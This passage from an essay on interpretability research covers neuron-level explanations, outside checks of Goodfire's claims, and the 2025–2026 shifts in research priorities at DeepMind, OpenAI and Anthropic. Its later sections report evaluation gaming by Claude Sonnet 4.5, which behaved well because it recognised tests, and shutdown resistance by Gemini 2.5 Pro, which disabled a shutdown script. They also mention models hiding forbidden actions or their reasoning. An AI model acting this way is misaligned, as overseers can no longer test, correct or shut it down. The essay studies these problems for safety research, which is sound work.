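A neuron can have more than one mode. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest usually have a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

Other researchers sort by meaning instead. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of concepts and describes each one separately. The two approaches can disagree. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the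 neuron makes "John" more likely as the next word. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention "John".

Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline because a method for grouping subcircuits might find a few tidy modes wherever researchers apply it. If random directions had equally tidy modes, the result would be evidence about the method rather than evidence that neurons are special.

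### Testing the descriptions

A description should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict what it does. For neurons with several modes, Tigges and colleagues test whether a judge model can match a passage to the right mode. Their other tests gave these results:

| Test | What a language model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicts whether the neuron will be active in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
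| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token when the neuron is strongly active | Repairs 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Input synthesis | Writes new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

Detection against random text is a fairly easy test. Suppose a neuron is active only on the names of French cities, but its description says "European cities". The judge would make mistakes on passages about Madrid or Rome, but a random sample hardly ever includes such passages, so the judge would still be right almost every time.

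The simulation test is closer to the one Gao recommends for features. The researchers ablate a neuron, replace its activations with the predicted ones, and measure how much of the damage this undoes. They report the result as a share of the maximum that could be restored. For example, if that maximum were 80% of the total damage, a score of 73% would mean that the predicted activations undo about 58% of the total (0.73 × 0.8). The test also covers only strong activations, so it doesn't show how well the descriptions predict weak ones.

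Input synthesis is perhaps the most impressive result, because a description that merely fitted the corpus examples would be unlikely to lead to text that activates the neuron more strongly than they do. But the test can't detect what a description leaves out. Someone who knew only about the Colorado mode could write text full of Colorado place names and get a very strong activation without discovering the tornado mode.

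These tests are a big improvement on 2023, when researchers scored most descriptions only by correlation. But their results (95% accuracy and 73% of repairable damage) can't be compared directly with the 1.7%, which is based on correlations above 0.7.

### Checks from outside Goodfire

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reported in February that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, partly to build the next version of its main product. Outside evidence is therefore especially valuable. So far, it supports some of the claims more than others.

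A group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on weak activations with 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons still rose, because the larger models have so many more:

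| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also points out that the model in Goodfire's paper has a shared expert that runs on every token, which Goodfire left intact. Counting that expert, Goodfire kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%. Weak activations still seem to contribute little in this model, but the 92.2% figure overstates how much researchers can ignore, and the dense models in the study need a larger share of their neurons.

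In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, responding strongly to few kinds of token, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not carry over. A study of the 90% claim itself was still to come at the end of November.

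Stronger support comes from researchers with no connection to Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits traced through MLP neurons are as sparse as those traced through sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap's finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because it concerns single cases and doesn't show that a neuron's uses are related across all texts.

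In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found the same weakness in sparse autoencoders. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models given extra training. Using neurons requires no second network, so trying them first takes little compute.

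*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also gives older evidence against using neurons. It compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image model, with the directions that capture the most variation in its activations. The directions gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. This is weak evidence against Cammarata, who argues that later architectures made neurons more readable, but it shows that the result depends on the network.

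### What a list of neurons leaves out

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* called the essay cause for optimism, while accepting that Cammarata may well be wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered it solid work that some people had overhyped, and noted that the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. He also quoted a post that listed Gao, a co-author of the 2023 study, among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely fine.

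Nanda was more critical, calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still had more than one meaning.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that their understanding is complete. He suggested that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Greenblatt had raised the same problem for a program made of readable pieces. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token, which form about 41 billion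 pairs.

Shone and Dunlap's work on facts is a less dramatic example. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could understand them, but couldn't predict the model's answer from any single description. Descriptions of MLP neurons also don't explain why attention heads move information from one position to another.

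Cammarata answers that understanding builds on itself, as in a crossword. Each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out only the parts related to, say, deception. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

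Explaining a model with all of its own neurons avoids the error that transcoders leave, but makes the explanation much longer. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, but more than a fifth of what the MLPs did ended up in error terms. At 20 words per neuron, the descriptions for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would run to 5.7 million words. Arora and colleagues found that circuits for a single prompt can be far smaller, but these explain only that prompt.

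A harder test would be to replace every neuron in a layer, then in the whole model, with predictions from the neurons' descriptions. The 73% score comes from repairing the damage to one neuron at a time while the rest of the network runs normally. When Redwood Research scrubbed several parts of an explanation together, the combined score was much lower than for any one part. Neuron descriptions could have the same problem, since errors in some predictions would affect the inputs to others.

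## What three laboratories decided about full understanding

Interpretability researchers have largely seen the same evidence, but they disagree about whether to keep trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was now prioritising problems where progress would be useful sooner. The same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing for himself and not for the company, published a defence of full understanding. A year later, Anthropic's team announced a change in priorities similar to DeepMind's.

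### DeepMind's turn to practical problems

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why the DeepMind team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still have a large error that shows no sign of going away, and self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. The team saw some progress on models built to be readable, but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

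Newer models add another difficulty because they often reason at length and use tools over many steps. An attribution graph explains the prediction of one token. If a model writes 5,000 tokens, a full account would have to cover 5,000 predictions and how each depends on the earlier text, including tool outputs.

The team also saw new opportunities, because recent models do things that matter for safety, such as noticing when they are being tested, and researchers can now train a model to have a hidden goal and check whether others find it. Above all, the team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to turn out well. It thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, so it particularly values research that produces useful results in that time.

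Nanda, Engels and colleagues want researchers to tie each project to a "proxy task", which gives a measurable result on today's models. One of their examples goes like this:

1. Start with a way to help AGI go well. People need to be able to evaluate how future models behave.
2. Choose a goal that would contribute to this, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests.
3. Choose a proxy task. Take a current model that acts differently in tests and try to suppress the behaviour.
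4. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Develop new methods only if these fail.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that confirms what they found.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey used a steering vector to weaken this awareness. Researchers usually calculate such a vector from a pair of contrasting prompts:

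v = h_test − h_ordinary

Here h_test and h_ordinary are the model's activations on a prompt that looks like a test and on one that doesn't. The researchers then replace the activation h with h − αv, where α sets the strength. When they partly suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Subtracting a vector can also have side effects, so the model may not have been hiding all of this misbehaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such experiments.

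The team calls ambitious work "one bet among several" and doesn't think it is useless or should stop. They can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment. They claim only that the next researcher to join the field is more likely to make a difference by working on practical problems. They would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if it worked on an important task, and they remain interested in using sparse autoencoders to look for evidence of scheming. Members of the team disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do.

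Nanda's personal view, which he had given in his interview with Wiblin, is more pessimistic than the team's statement. He thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao mainly argues that understanding a model can settle questions that observing its behaviour can't. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture can mislead. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and a programmer using one often finds several wrong assumptions at once.

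Suppose an honest model passes every safety test and a scheming model passes 95% of them. If the tests are independent, researchers need about 45 passes in a row to cut the odds of scheming versus honesty tenfold, because 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.1. If the scheming model recognises every test, no number of passes will distinguish it from an honest one. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't necessarily scheming, but its score of 0% shows that passing a test can be weak evidence of honesty.

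Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply. He thinks many practical methods will definitely fail at some point, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

Third, he argues that researchers can measure progress without precisely defining full understanding. The two tests he proposes are far from saturated, but he sees a large improvement since 2022 on weaker measures. The circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 small used 26 whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team's sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks he considers roughly as complex. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be readable instead of explaining an existing one.

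These arguments are mostly about how valuable full understanding would be. They don't show that anyone can achieve it, and Gao accepts that it may be impossible. The comparison with debugging also better supports aiming for partial understanding, since programmers rarely need to understand a whole program to fix one fault. A commenter on his essay similarly said that a research plan aimed at debugging would look quite different.

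OpenAI's actions fit either strategy. It supported the research on weight-sparse models. In November 2026, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's main job is to monitor and debug training runs, which is a practical use. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons, though this interest doesn't commit the company to Gao's goal.

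### Anthropic's hopes in 2025 and its priorities in 2026

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was much more optimistic than DeepMind's team would be that December. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he described an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of problems in a model, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He said he would bet strongly on having this within five to ten years. Anthropic's official goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

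Amodei feared that even this might be too slow, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Those features would cover at most about 3% of the concepts, or closer to 1% excluding features that never activate.

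On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand models fully by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

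One reason is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Anthropic team therefore wants to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

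Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have caused real incidents. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

It continues to do basic science on how models think and generalise. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. The original lens averages many measurements, some very noisy, of how small changes to an activation affect later results. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, averages the measurements within each cluster, and learns how much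 weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the bad clusters. They report, as a preliminary result, that it found intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably in their tests. A tool like this can show that a model represents a concept such as Texas, but it doesn't trace how the model got there.

Lindsey describes full decomposition as the team's historical focus, so it is no longer the main aim. But the growing need for monitoring and investigations would be a reason to change priorities even if decomposition were going well. The shift is therefore weaker evidence against full understanding than DeepMind's statement, which names specific technical obstacles.

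Around the same time, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This was a company decision, made a year after the interpretability team began changing course.

The new priorities are compatible with the company's goal for 2027, because a monitor could detect most problems without anyone fully understanding the model. But the priorities move away from the route Amodei described, which led from features to circuits and then to automated searches for millions of circuits. It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has reached the goal, because nobody knows how many problems a model has.

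### Partial explanations against simpler methods

DeepMind's position depends partly on whether incomplete explanations have been worth the effort. In these cases, they have rarely beaten simpler methods:

| Task | Interpretability tools | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B | Autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar prompts | A linear probe did better |
| Suppress test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 | Autoencoders didn't beat steering | A steering vector from one pair of prompts worked |
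| Explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown | Not used | Reading its reasoning and changing the prompt worked |
| Find a flaw planted in a model | Helped some of the teams that succeeded | No direct comparison in Amodei's account |

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview for general readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar conclusion about attempts to use feature dictionaries for practical tasks such as lie detection.

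The Sonnet 4.5 result is good evidence that access to a model's activations is useful, but a steering vector doesn't explain anything. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that the key result wasn't mechanistic interpretability and that Lindsey's team had a highly incomplete understanding of the model. They still think interpretability researchers were the right people for the job, because such researchers are used to working with activations.

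In the shutdown case, Gemini was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team concluded from its reasoning, without needing its activations, that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

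The DeepMind team still credits sparse autoencoders with helping researchers find unexpected things, such as a hidden goal and a model's internal signals for whether it knows facts about a person or thing. These are real discoveries, but a fair test of the tools would give them to some teams, limit other teams to simpler methods, and compare how many flaws each group finds.

The ranking could also change. Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because the model wrote down the conflict. If newer models write down less of their reasoning, as Lindsey fears, this method will catch fewer problems. Probes and steering vectors would still work without written reasoning, which is a reason to look inside models but not necessarily to explain them fully.

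### Whether usefulness measures understanding

Nanda, Engels and colleagues think people should judge ambitious research by its results on tasks rather than by its approximation error. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and came to regret how they had measured progress. They could reduce the error at a given number of active features, but they didn't know how low it needed to be or what reducing it further would let anyone do. They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on tasks.

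Gao instead wants stricter tests of whether an explanation matches the model. Greenblatt's scale converts a rise in loss into lost training compute, which partly answers DeepMind's question about what an error means. But the scale doesn't measure whether a dictionary would help find a dishonest model.

Success on a task is a poor measure of understanding if the task doesn't require any, as the steering vector shows. A task can also stop representing the problem it stands for. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only notices when a model explicitly says it should lie. Suppose it catches 99% of these explicit lies and 5% of all others. If 95% of the lies in a benchmark are explicit, it catches 94% of them. If only 10% of the lies in real use are explicit, it catches about 14%, so the benchmark score is useless as a guide to real use. The DeepMind team therefore wants researchers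 to keep looking for ways their tasks could mislead them.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because DeepMind accepts tasks that test understanding itself. For example, researchers can find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a behaviour, or use an explanation to write inputs that fool the model. OpenAI's circuit for counting brackets passes the second test, since researchers used it to predict errors on long lists. Both Gao and DeepMind should be impressed by a result like this.

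A correct prediction can fit more than one explanation. In the shutdown case, the team predicted that a clearer instruction would make Gemini comply, and it did. But a model with some preference for finishing its work might also comply with a sufficiently firm instruction. The experiment and Gemini's written reasoning both support the idea that it was confused, but neither shows which internal process produced the choice. That may not matter for a practical question about this model, but it would matter for predicting what the model would do under a weaker, untested instruction.

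A broader objection is that the most important discoveries have no obvious use at first. One commenter on DeepMind's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from gradual improvements. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that open-ended research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and think some of the field should do it. But they expect researchers to do too much of it anyway, because it is enjoyable.

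Neither comment settles how much of the field should do each kind of work. People remember Newton but not the many curious researchers whose ideas led nowhere. Lindsey's team at Anthropic also doesn't clearly belong to either side. According to DeepMind's post, he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and his team often explores freely until it understands what is happening. DeepMind considers the team unusually successful at this but doesn't expect most researchers to be able to do the same.

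Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations. The others include studying how models change during training and having models interpret themselves.

### What carries over from small models

Gao thinks small models are steps towards larger ones. With a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, researchers could look for recurring patterns and use them to build a readable GPT-2. DeepMind's team is more sceptical. It doesn't consider toy models, or even GPT-2 small, good places to start exploring, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that larger models don't have. It still thinks such projects can be great, but wants a more convincing case for them.

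Methods and general phenomena have often transferred to other models. Researchers used sparse autoencoders on a model with 512 neurons and later on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found self-repair in GPT-2 small and then in several other model families. Results from tiny networks that use waves to add numbers gave researchers a reason to look for similar structure in language models, and they found some evidence of it.

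Specific explanations have transferred less well, as the different algorithms for modular addition and the different circuits for the two-name task showed. It is more encouraging that the long lists caused errors in both OpenAI's sparse models and dense ones, but those models were of similar ability. Nobody had built the readable GPT-1 when Gao wrote his essay, so his larger plan remained untested.

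Research on the newest models also goes out of date, but later. A vector that suppresses test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 won't necessarily do anything useful in its successors, whose activations may be arranged differently. Researchers would have to calculate a new vector and check its side effects. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that most findings about current models are not directly useful for safety and are mainly valuable for showing which methods work. They also admit that much of the field's work transfers poorly, and suggest that researchers who expect AI to change radically study questions that have stayed relevant across different kinds of networks, such as superposition.
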